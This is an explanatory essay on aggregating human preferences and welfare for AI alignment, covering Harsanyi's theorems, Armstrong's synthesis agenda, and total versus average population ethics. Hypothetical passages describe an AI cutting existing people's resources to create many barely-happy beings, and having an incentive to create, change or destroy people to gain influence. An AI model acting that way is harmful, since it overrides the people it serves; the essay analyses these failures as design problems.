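# Aggregating individual preferences over populations when an AI synthesises human values

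## From many people's preferences to one objective

Preference aggregation combines what several individuals want into a single ranking of their options. Economists and political theorists study it mostly for a fixed group, such as the voters in an election. Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, deals with choices that also determine who will exist and how many. Both subjects are relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A designer who wants a powerful system to pursue one objective on everybody's behalf has to specify how to combine different people's preferences. If the system can affect how many people will ever exist, the designer also has to specify how much an extra life counts.

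A *welfare level* is a number for how well a life goes for the person living it. Zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so a life at 0.2 is only just worth having. A *utility function* gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds that the person prefers. Welfare and utility can easily differ, since a parent may prefer a world in which her own life goes worse and her child's goes better. An *aggregation rule* turns many people's numbers into one number for the whole world, for example by adding them or taking their mean. Ten people at welfare 10 score 100 by addition and 10 by the mean.

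### Three things to aggregate

"Aggregating preferences" can refer to three different tasks. The first is reconciling conflicting desires within one person, who might want to be thin and also want cake. The second is merging different people's utility functions into one function for the group. The third is combining the welfare of everyone in a possible world, where the input is how well their lives go, regardless of what people want.

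People's utilities and people's welfare are the easiest to run together, and population size is where the confusion does damage. Take five small worlds:

| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at welfare 10 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 10, and 10 more at 4 |
| B | 20 people at 7.5 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 0.2 |
| E | 1 person at 11 |

Suppose the ten people of A control an AI system that could turn their world into Z by creating 990 more people and leaving everyone with very few resources. Adding up welfare favours Z, by 200 to 100. Adding up the ten people's utility functions may favour A by any margin, because people can have preferences about population size and these ten may all want a small population. They might instead all want a huge one, and choose Z even though it would make them much worse off. The other 990 don't exist when the choice is made, so they have no preferences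 to collect. A designer could count the preferences they would have, but then whose preferences count would depend on which option is chosen.

The usual technical argument for adding people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, restate it for an AI system. Suppose that the system and every person obey the axioms of expected utility theory (roughly, their choices under risk are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them). Suppose also that all the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers x to y whenever all of them do. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum,

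U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights: somebody who did not know which of the n people he would turn out to be should give each the same probability. The sum runs over a fixed list of people, though. For the ten people of A it combines their views on whether Z should come about, and it leaves open whether the other 990 belong on the list.

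Even with a fixed list, preferences about other people are hard to aggregate. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers three ways to handle them in his post *Combining individual preference utility functions*. The first is to weight everybody's utilities by intensity and add them, which may give a majority too much power over how others live. The second is to remove all preferences about other people before adding, but this also removes most of what people want from their society, including the wish that others have basic human rights. The third is to remove only the anti-altruistic preferences, such as a wish that somebody suffer, but these are hard to separate from the rest because wanting higher status for oneself shades into wanting lower status for others.

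The choice between these matters a great deal for population questions, because a view on how many people there should be is a view about other people. If we exclude all such views, the ten people of A can rank the worlds only by their own lives.

A developer may collect yet another kind of preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences (about what is good for oneself), all-things-considered preferences (which include moral and social concerns) and elicited preferences (the answers a particular questionnaire draws). Their example is a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most users say they would enjoy having it. Counting those answers gives a fair estimate of immediate enjoyment but a poor one of what the same users would judge right after thinking about the law and the writers.

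### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for *synthesis*, his term for constructing a single utility function from one person's many partial and conflicting preferences. He explains it plainly in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2019 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute.

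The agenda starts from a result Armstrong had proved with Sören Mindermann, that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences. Someone who takes an apple instead of an orange may want the apple and choose well, or want the orange and choose against that preference. Favouring simpler explanations does not settle which is true. Inferring preferences therefore requires an assumption about where they are found. Armstrong places them in people's mental models, the small internal pictures they use to judge one outcome better than another.

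A *partial preference* is a preference inside such a model that compares situations along one respect, other things equal. In *partial preferences and models*, Armstrong formalises this by splitting the variables that describe the world into a foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and a background z, which she is not. A partial preference picks two foreground settings, y⁺ and y⁻, and holds that y⁺ with z is a better world than y⁻ with z, for every z in the normal range. Somebody deciding whether to walk or run home has her tiredness and her health in the foreground. Deaths from malaria are in the background, and are irrelevant unless they reach something like 99.999% of the population. Armstrong later dropped this version, explaining in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* that it compares only two fixed settings, so it could not express a thought as simple as "the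 more people smile, the better the world is". This is a problem for questions about population, where most of the relevant thoughts have that form.

One can find partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions, which have to be short because a long conversation may create new preferences. Some questions call up several preferences at once, and someone then has to separate them. In *simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all ten die. An answer mixes feelings about lives, risk, duty and religious objects.

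Each partial preference also needs a weight for how strongly the person feels about it. The procedure then groups similar preferences and generalises them. For example, it takes a wish to see a particular film with a particular friend, adds other wishes about films and company, and forms a judgement that covers all worlds, but only in that one respect. Armstrong would leave much of this to ordinary machine learning.

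The generalised preferences are still on different scales, and *normalisation* means rescaling them so that they can be weighed against each other. Suppose a person has three possible evenings: the cinema with a friend, the cinema alone, or a night in with a cake. For company, she scores them 8, 2 and 2. For cake, on a different scale, she scores them 0, 0 and 300. If the raw numbers are added, the night in beats the cinema with a friend by 302 to 8, only because of the units. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong favours mean-max normalisation, which gives the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. The company scores become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the cake scores become −0.5, −0.5 and 1. If she cares twice as much about company as about cake, the weighted sums are 1.5 for the cinema with a friend, −1.5 for the cinema alone and 0 for the night in.

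This works, but the result depends on which options are on the list. Adding two more evenings with the friend but no cake (a walk and a dinner) changes the averages. Company then counts for twice as much relative to cake, though nothing about the person has changed. Armstrong says he found no normalisation with all the formal properties one would want.

In a later method, described in *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, each preference sets a target distance between outcomes. If a preference of weight 3 ranks H above G, and no other preference mentions either, then U(H) exceeds U(G) by 3. Where preferences disagree, the method uses the utility function that minimises the sum of squared differences from the target distances. A rival preference of weight 1 for G over H would shrink the gap from 3 to 1.

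Addition is the default only for preferences about the world. For preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, Armstrong prefers a smooth minimum, an aggregate close to the lowest value.

People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much weight they should get. By default, the wish to be thin has no special priority over the wish to eat the cake on the table. Many people want their long-term aims to prevail more often, and this meta-preference increases the influence of those aims according to its own weight. To avoid circularity, a meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it in some order. Other preferences can outweigh a meta-preference. For example, a vague desire to live by a formal code should not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the method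 of synthesis itself, as when a philosopher wants simple principles to count for more.

Armstrong ends with a utility function, even though people plainly do not have one, for the practical reason that circular preferences drift. If somebody would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse again, where she stops depends on the order of the offers. He would rather fix an adequate function close to what she wants now. He also distrusts refining her values until they are perfectly consistent, because very simple values are the easiest to make consistent, and the refinement may throw away most of what she cared about.

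### What the agenda leaves open

Armstrong's agenda covers only the preferences of a single person. He mentions ways to combine different people's utility functions, from a weighted sum to rules that protect rights, but sets this aside as a diversion from the main work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he calls population ethics one of the big remaining questions, along with which animals and other possibly conscious beings should count.

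He also acknowledges that the procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, since the brain contains no definitive list of preferences to check the result against. Different reasonable choices about grouping, scaling and weighting give different functions, and he hopes that all of them would be acceptable. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that ethics has a correct answer. If a world really is better the more total welfare it contains, a synthesis of people's preferences could miss that, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error. The synthesis corrects preferences that rest on false factual beliefs but not cruelty, so a cruel person gets a cruel utility function. The result therefore depends heavily on whether scope insensitivity, people's weak response to large numbers, is a mistake or something they actually want.

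Some preferences are underdefined because nobody has ever considered the situation, and this difficulty probably matters more for population than for anything else. Armstrong regards contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences as fairly tractable, and underdefined ones as the hard case. In the interview he imagines people bred to want to be slaves without enjoying it, a case where the usual objections to slavery no longer agree. He then mentions an AI that can create vast numbers of intelligent beings, and says that our starting instincts would be almost useless there. So the method has the least to work with when choosing between something like A and something like Z at cosmic scale. Armstrong's later work took up this problem in general form. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he treats how goals should carry over when an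 agent's model of the world changes as the central question of AI risk.

### The objection that preferences are the wrong material

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, with the decision to build on preferences. They call the dominant approach to alignment *preferentist* and break it into four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
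- A system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system aligned with many people acts to satisfy their aggregate preferences.

They object that a preference shows only that somebody ranks x above y, not why. People work out their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, and without those it is hard to tell how a preference should extend to a new case. Sometimes people have no ranking at all. Someone choosing between a democracy in which they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better and still not think them equal. A utility function has to give both options a number, so it cannot represent the missing ranking. Comparisons between different people make this worse, and the authors think each one needs a moral justification that utility theory does not supply.

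They add that, in practice, a single system optimising humanity's aggregate preferences would face the computational problems of central planning, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building it has the incentive to make it impartial. They still accept learned preferences for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people trade off their values readily enough. For broader systems, they want standards that fit each system's social role and are negotiated by the people affected.

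Armstrong's agenda avoids some of these problems because it starts from judgements inside people's mental models, which carry more content than bare choices, and uses meta-preferences to bring in some of people's reasons. The objection about gaps still applies. Armstrong said in 2019 that utility functions can capture pretty much any form of preference, but they have to fill in a ranking where a person has none.

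Later papers have mostly added to the objection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" in place of bare preferences. *Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target and would align AI with what people aspire to on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences come in layers and form partly through interaction with the system, so it is unclear which layer has authority. None of these papers defends aggregate preferences as the goal, but the practice seems to have continued without a defence, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preferentist approach as the dominant technical paradigm.

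Better material would still leave the population question open. The proposal for role-specific standards works well for systems such as journey planners, which never have to compare A with Z. But a system that can affect how many people will exist needs a standard for doing so, and whoever negotiates that standard has to decide who takes part. Only the ten people of A can take part, so someone else has to judge how much the lives of the 990 others in Z would add.

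## Adding up everyone's welfare

The simplest way to judge how much the 990 extra lives in Z would add is to count their welfare along with everybody else's. According to the *total view*, one world is better than another exactly when the sum of welfare in it is larger. A new person at welfare 4 then adds as much as raising an existing person from 4 to 8. The five worlds score as follows:

| World | Sum | Total |
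|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 10 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 × 10 + 10 × 4 | 140 |
| B | 20 × 7.5 | 150 |
| Z | 1,000 × 0.2 | 200 |
| E | 1 × 11 | 11 |

The low score of E counts in favour of the total view. *Population Ethics*, a survey article from an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone would prefer our world of about 8 billion people to a world with one slightly happier inhabitant. The total view also explains why human extinction would be so bad. A civilisation might last for billions of years, and its end would prevent all the welfare that future people would have had.

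The main objection to the view is Z's high score. The view's supporters reply with arguments from general principles, the best known of which is Harsanyi's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians said we should add up people's happiness, but they gave almost no argument for adding. Harsanyi supplied one in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate his aggregation theorem in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer. As in the version for an AI system, each person's ranking and the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. Here, though, each person's ranking orders prospects (options with uncertain outcomes) by how good they are for that person, and the overall ranking orders them by how good they are overall.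 Under the remaining axiom, which economists call *ex ante Pareto*, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory lets us measure how good an outcome is by finding a gamble that is equally good. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, bananas are the best fruit for both Ann and Bob, and coconuts are the worst. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.6. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the overall scale, giving both people coconuts counts as 0 and giving both bananas counts as 1. The problem is to work out how good it is overall to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

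1. Consider two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Either toss gives Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and gives Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
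3. The overall value of a toss is the average value of its two outcomes. Writing V for overall value, with Ann's fruit first, we get ½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry). So V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).
4. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so the overall ranking has to follow hers. V(apple, coconut) is therefore 0.6 times some weight w, where w is the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. In the same way, V(coconut, strawberry) is 0.5 times a weight v for Bob.

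The answer is the weighted sum of the two people's utilities, 0.6w + 0.5v. If the weights w and v are both 0.5, the sum is 0.55. The argument extends to any fixed number of people.

The theorem does not make the weights equal. Ann's gambles fix her scale and Bob's fix his, but nothing so far compares the two scales. Greaves accepts this criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and points to later versions of the theorem that get equal weights by adding an axiom of impartiality.

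Someone who cares about equality will probably object to step 2. In the together toss, Ann and Bob end up about equally well off however the coin lands. In the apart toss, one of them always gets the worst fruit while the other does better. Greaves grants that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of individualism, on which the overall good depends only on what is good for individuals, not on the interests of a state above them. His defence is strong because the apart toss gives neither Ann nor Bob a worse prospect, but it will not persuade people who think an outcome can be unfair even if everyone had the same prospects beforehand.

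### Are the utilities welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark granted that overall good might be a sum of the utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles, but objected that Harsanyi had not shown that those utilities measure welfare.

Suppose that, for each of two people, a life at welfare 4 for certain is as good a prospect as an even chance of a life at 0 or 10. On Harsanyi's scale, the utility of 4 is then halfway between the utilities of 0 and 10, although 4 is less than halfway in welfare. With equal weights, a world where both people are at 4 has the same sum of utilities as a world where one is at 0 and the other at 10, but the sums of welfare are 8 and 10. A system that maximised the sum of utilities would in effect give priority to the worse off, and a utilitarian who wanted to add up welfare would disagree with it.

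Greaves replies by asking where the welfare numbers come from. We may be confident that a life at 10 is better than a life at 4, but it is much less clear what would make the step from 4 to 10 exactly one and a half times as large as the step from 0 to 4. She argues that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not settle which of several possible scales they referred to. Harsanyi was therefore free to adopt the scale derived from gambles, and the dispute is mostly about words.

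Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi in another way. They start with an observer who adds up utility as the classical utilitarians did, and assume that her ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. They then prove that the utilities in her sum must be the kind measured by people's choices between gambles. So a utilitarian who thinks the utility she adds up differs from that kind has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries.

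These replies seem adequate as long as the same people exist whatever we choose. They help less with population questions, because we can't work out which level of welfare counts as zero from gambles among possible lives.

### When the number of people can change

Greaves's statement of the theorem assumes a fixed population. Adding 1 to all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choices between gambles. In a fixed population, it doesn't change the overall ranking either, because every total rises by the same amount. But when populations differ in size, the ranking can change. If we add 1 to everyone's level in our table, A scores 110 and Z scores 1,200, but if we subtract 1, A scores 90 and Z scores −800. To extend the theorem to populations of different sizes, we need a reason to keep adding up welfare and a way to decide which level of welfare counts as zero.

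The main reason to go on adding up welfare is *separability*, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Separability was already part of Harsanyi's case for a fixed population. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a separability theorem that supports adding without using probabilities. Fleming first proved it in 1952, and Harsanyi took it up.

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, give a short version for populations of any size. They imagine a planner who ranks population profiles, where a profile lists how many people are in each possible position in life. They assume three things:

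- The planner can rank any two profiles, and the ranking is transitive.
- If the planner prefers profile I to profile J, she also prefers I plus K to J plus K, for any further population K. This is separability, and they call it the Union axiom.
- If K is better than L, then enough copies of K will make up for any bad start. Whatever I and J are, I with n copies of K is better than J with n copies of L, for some n. Mathematicians call this an Archimedean axiom.

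These assumptions hold exactly when each position can be given a number such that the planner ranks profiles by adding up the numbers of everyone in them. She can change the unit of measurement but cannot move the zero. A position's number is positive if adding a person in that position makes the world better, negative if it makes the world worse, and zero if it does neither.

The Union axiom is attractive in practice because it lets a planner ignore people her choice doesn't affect. Suppose she is choosing between two local policies, and a distant region will have the same population K under both. It would be odd if she had to find out how many people live there, and how well off they are, before she could choose. A planner who rejects the axiom may need that information about every distant place and about everyone who has ever lived.

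The Archimedean axiom is easier to doubt. Rusonik and Gilboa compare saving a person's life with raising a person's income from $1,000 to $1,100 a month. The axiom implies that one death is acceptable if enough people each get the extra $100. They do not present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and they expect many people to find adding up welfare reasonable in some settings and unreasonable in others.

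Their theorem also leaves the planner to decide where to set the zero of the welfare scale. They interpret zero as the point where she thinks people would be indifferent between existing and not existing. But a planner who subtracts 3 from each person's welfare before adding, so that anyone below 3 counts as a loss, also satisfies all three axioms. The total view also requires that zero be set where a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

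*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gets closer to the total view and covers uncertain prospects. One of its main assumptions is that a prospect is better for society if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Another is that a prospect is better for a person if it gives her a better chance of reaching each level of welfare or higher. The second assumption applies only to people who are certain to exist, so it never requires us to compare a person's life with her non-existence. Together with some further axioms, these assumptions imply that we should maximise expected total welfare. Anyone who rejects the total view therefore has to reject at least one principle that looks harmless on its own.

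### The mere addition argument

Another argument leads towards Z without assuming the total view. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the *mere addition paradox*, and A, A+ and B are a small version of it.

Population A has ten people at welfare 10. A+ has the same ten people, still at 10, plus ten more at 4, whose lives are worth living. Adding them does not seem to make the world worse. In B, all twenty are at 7.5, so the first ten lose 2.5 each and the others gain 3.5 each. B has a higher total than A+ (150 against 140), a higher average (7.5 against 7) and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.

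The same two moves lead from B to Z. First we add 980 people to B at welfare 0.05, which brings the total to 199. We then level everyone to 0.2, for a total of 200. The levelling raises the average slightly, from 0.199 to 0.2, and makes everyone equal. Someone might reject it because it takes 7.3 from each of twenty people to give 0.15 to each of 980. We can make the steps gentler by repeating the pattern that led from A to B. In each round we double the population by adding people at 40% of the current level, then bring everyone to 75% of that level. Nobody loses more than a quarter of their welfare in any round. Starting from A, 14 rounds produce 163,840 people at about 0.18.

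Parfit stated the result for much larger numbers in 1984 and named it the *repugnant conclusion*. The conclusion is that for any population of ten billion or more people, all with excellent lives, some far larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows from the total view because ten billion people at a welfare level of 10 have a total of 100 billion, and more than 500 billion people at 0.2 have a higher total.

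Appealing to values other than welfare does not avoid the problem because, as *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* notes, the two populations are supposed to be roughly equal in every other respect. The conclusion is therefore a difficulty for any theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal.

### Replies to the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. They say that lives worth living are good, so enough of them can outweigh a smaller number of excellent lives. They add that every alternative has drawbacks. Several impossibility theorems prove that no theory can satisfy all the principles that people find plausible, and *Population Ethics* points out that the total view satisfies every principle in those theorems except the one that rules out the repugnant conclusion.

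Others think we should distrust our reaction to Z. People have little feel for very large numbers and are bad at judging what many small amounts add up to. They may choose the world they would rather live in. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life. The standard example is a life of nothing but muzak and potatoes, which some philosophers think would not be worth living at all.

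Our Z has only 1,000 people, a number anyone can grasp, so the difficulty of imagining billions cannot explain why someone would still prefer A to this Z. The point about bad lives is stronger here, because nobody has a clear idea of what a life at 0.2 is like, and a small mistake about where zero lies would reverse the ranking.

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by twenty-nine researchers. They agree that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They take no position on whether it is true, and they disagree about why it should count for less. Some accept it, and others think the idea of a life worth living is too unclear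 for the question to make sense. They also report that Parfit, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

One argument in the statement, from Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, shows that rival views face the same problem when the choice leaves some people unaffected. Suppose 10,000 people live at welfare 0 whatever we do, and we can add either the ten people of A or the thousand people of Z. Adding A's people brings average welfare to about 0.010, and adding Z's to about 0.018, so even someone who cares only about the average should add Z's people. The problem is therefore a weaker reason to reject the total view in particular, though it may equally be a reason to look for a better theory than either the total or the average view.

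The statement also suggests that the conclusion may not matter in practice, because the enormous population it requires may never be possible. That is more reassuring for a government planning for the next century than for the designer of a system that might be able to create vast numbers of beings.

The remaining reply is to raise the zero point. On a *critical-level view*, adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some positive level. Each life counts for its welfare minus that level. With a critical level of 3, the scores become:

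| World | Total view | Critical level of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 |
| A+ | 140 | 80 |
| B | 150 | 90 |
| Z | 200 | −2,800 |
| E | 11 | 8 |

Z is now far worse than A, and separability still holds. B is still better than A, so the mere addition argument works until the added lives have welfare below 3.

The drawback is that lives worth living can now count as bad. Adding a hundred people at welfare 2 lowers the score by 100, while adding ten people at −5 lowers it by only 80. Creating ten people whose lives are worth avoiding therefore scores better than creating a hundred whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this kind of result a *sadistic conclusion*. Larger numbers can also still make up for lower welfare above the critical level, since 351 people at 3.2 score slightly more than A. Whether this is acceptable depends on how good a life at 3.2 is.

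A *critical-range view* replaces the single level with a range, say from 0 to 3. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, and it blocks the mere addition argument if the added lives fall within the range. However, it also makes A and Z incomparable, so the view does not rank A above Z, and no utility function can represent it.

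### Adding up people's utilities in an AI system

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. According to the post, an AI that obeys expected utility theory but maximises anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities, such as a sum with an extra term for equality, may choose an option that everyone thinks is worse.

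The argument again assumes a fixed population, now with fixed preferences too. The post acknowledges that if the AI kept updating its list of people, anyone who wanted more influence would have an incentive to create people who shared their preferences, or to change or destroy people who didn't. The AI might have the same incentive. Fixing the list at the people alive now removes that incentive, but then future people matter only to the extent that someone alive today cares about them.

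Even with a fixed list, a plain weighted sum can give a majority the kind of power over others that worried Armstrong. Suppose sixty people mildly want a religious minority to give up its practices, with an intensity of 1 each, and the minority's thirty members want to continue, with an intensity of 1.5 each. Suppression wins by 60 to 45. If the system first removes preferences about how other people live, the minority wins by 45 to 0.

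Armstrong argues for removing at least the hostile preferences because people might agree to it themselves. Most people care more about running their own lives than about running other people's, so a majority could support a bargain in which everybody gives up their say over others' lives to protect their say over their own. He would still count a wish to see criminals punished if the aim was to deter others or to give the victim satisfaction, but not if the aim was justice in the abstract.

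Removing every preference about other people would go too far. Suppose the ten people of A would each give up one point of welfare so that later generations could live well. If the system deletes that wish, and the later generations are not on its list, it will keep the ten points for the people of A even though all ten would object. Harsanyi's theorem is meant to prevent this sort of choice, which everyone opposes, so the example favours Armstrong's narrower proposal.

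A weighted sum also counts an extra unit of one person's utility the same however much that person already has and however little others have, which matters when the optimiser is powerful. A comment under the post on Harsanyi's theorem gives an extreme example. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% turned into staples, so both can't be satisfied. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, and looks like the obvious compromise. But if the paperclip agent has a weight of 0.51 and the other 0.49, the sum is highest when the AI makes paperclips for certain. With equal weights, the coin toss scores no better than choosing one of them outright.

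Each extra unit of resources usually benefits an ordinary person less than the one before, so a system that maximises total welfare will normally spread resources around. This no longer holds once the system can create new beings.

Suppose the AI in world A has 1,000 units of resources, and a person with r units has welfare √r. Sharing the units equally gives each of the ten people 100 units and a welfare of 10, for a total of 100. Suppose the AI can also create simple beings whose welfare is always 0.2, using one unit for each. An extra unit adds less than 0.2 to a person's welfare once she has more than 6.25 units. The AI therefore leaves each of the ten people with 6.25 units and a welfare of 2.5, and uses the rest to create 937 new beings. The total rises to about 212. If the AI later finds another million units, it uses them all to create more beings. A critical level of 3 would stop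 it from creating these beings, but if it could create beings with welfare 3.2 from one unit each, it would divide the resources in exactly the same way.

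## Averaging, and rules that give extra people less weight

An AI that adds up welfare may fill its world with beings at 0.2, because each of them adds something to the total. Dividing the total by the number of people removes this incentive. On the *average view*, one world is better than another exactly when it has more welfare per person:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n,

where w₁ to wₙ are the lifetime welfare levels of everyone who ever lives. If the AI in world A created a single being at 0.2, the average would fall from 10 to about 9.1, even if the original ten people lost nothing. The five worlds now score as follows:

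| World | Who lives in it | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 person at 11 | 11 | 11 |
| A | 10 people at 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 people at 7.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10, 10 at 4 | 7 | 140 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |

The average view reverses the total view's ranking, except that both put B above A+. On the average view, Z comes last, and the mere addition argument fails at its first step because A+ is worse than A.

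### The impartial observer

The best argument for averaging comes from Harsanyi, who also proved the theorem about adding. In 1953, and again in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he imagined an observer who must choose a society without knowing which member she will be. She has an equal chance of being each one, so she can't favour her own position.

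Suppose she cares only about her own welfare and maximises its expected value. In A+ she has an even chance of a life at 10 or a life at 4, so her expected welfare is 7. In a world of n people she has a 1/n chance of each life, so her expected welfare always equals the average. She would choose E first, then A. Harsanyi did not think the equal chances needed any further moral premise. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that a person's impersonal preferences, if rational, must follow the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities.

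When the number of people is fixed, the mean and the sum give the same ranking, so it doesn't matter which one the argument supports. When the number varies, which one it supports depends largely on whether the observer is certain to exist, as Harsanyi's observer is. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, though mostly critical of averaging, grants that selfish people would choose the average view from behind "a particularly natural version of the veil of ignorance", that is, without knowing who they will be.

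Suppose instead that she is one of 1,000 possible people, most of whom will never live if a small world is chosen. She has a 1% chance of living in A, at welfare 10. If never existing counts as 0, A is worth 0.1 to her and E is worth 0.011, while Z is worth 0.2, because she is certain to live in it. Her expected welfare is a world's total welfare divided by 1,000, so she ranks the worlds as the total view does.

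Neither version is obviously right. The first guarantees her a life in whichever world she picks, so the number of lives alone cannot make her worse off, which is close to assuming the average view at the start. The second requires her to treat never existing as something that could happen to her, with a welfare of 0, and many people doubt that this makes sense.

Grill (2023) makes a simpler case for averaging in *The Sum of Averages*. We can infer from a high average that the population is generally flourishing, although it may still be very unequal, whereas a very large total may only mean that there are very many people. Grill thinks that averaging matches what we want for the future, since we hope that the people born in 2100 will have good lives but don't hope that there will be a lot of them.

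### Objections to averaging

It is hard to believe that E is the best of the five worlds. Averaging also ranks one person at 11 above eight billion people at 10.9. Suppose the AI from the earlier example started with an empty world and 1,000 units of resources, and a person with r units again had welfare √r. To maximise average welfare, it would create one person and give her everything, for an average of 31.6. Sharing the resources among ten people would lower the average to 10.

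Grill accepts this implication and tries to explain why it looks so bad. A world with one inhabitant has almost no culture or diversity, and these may be valuable apart from anybody's welfare. To separate them from welfare, he suggests imagining that we add exact copies of existing lives, which bring extra welfare and little else. Anyone who values the copies less than different people must care about something besides welfare. The test is fair, but someone who thinks a happy copy is as good as any other happy person will still prefer A to E.

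Critics have also said that, on the average view, things would improve if everyone with below-average welfare died at once. This objection fails if we average over whole lives, as the formula above does, because people who die still count. If one of the people at 4 in A+ dies young and her lifetime welfare drops to 3, the average falls from 7 to 6.95.

The average view has more trouble with bad lives. Suppose the ten people of A must create either one person at −5 or ten people at 4. Creating the one bad life gives an average of 95/11, or about 8.6, while creating the ten good lives produces A+, which has an average of 7. On the average view, it is therefore better to create the bad life, so the view implies the sadistic conclusion, as critical-level views do. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist formulated this objection in 1995.

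Parfit had already described a related problem for the average view, which critical-level views with a positive level avoid. If ten people have a welfare of −10, adding another ten at −5 raises the average to −7.5. The average view counts this as an improvement, even though the first ten gain nothing and the added ten would be better off not living.

Another objection, also Parfit's, concerns people who died long ago. Suppose the people of A could have a child whose welfare would be 8. If nobody else has ever lived, the child lowers the average from 10 to about 9.8. Now suppose that 90 people lived in the distant past:

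| Welfare of the 90 | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| 12 | 11.80 | 11.76 |

On the average view, having the child makes the world better if the 90 had poor lives and worse if they had excellent ones. Parfit thought it absurd that a couple should need to consult research on ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children, and philosophers call this the *Egyptology objection*. It applies here because averaging violates separability.

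### Averaging at each time

Grill's answer is to take a separate average for each period and then add the averages together. If aₜ is the average lifetime welfare of the people born in period t, the value of the whole population is

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T.

The ancient Egyptians affect only the averages for their own periods, so the couple can ignore them.

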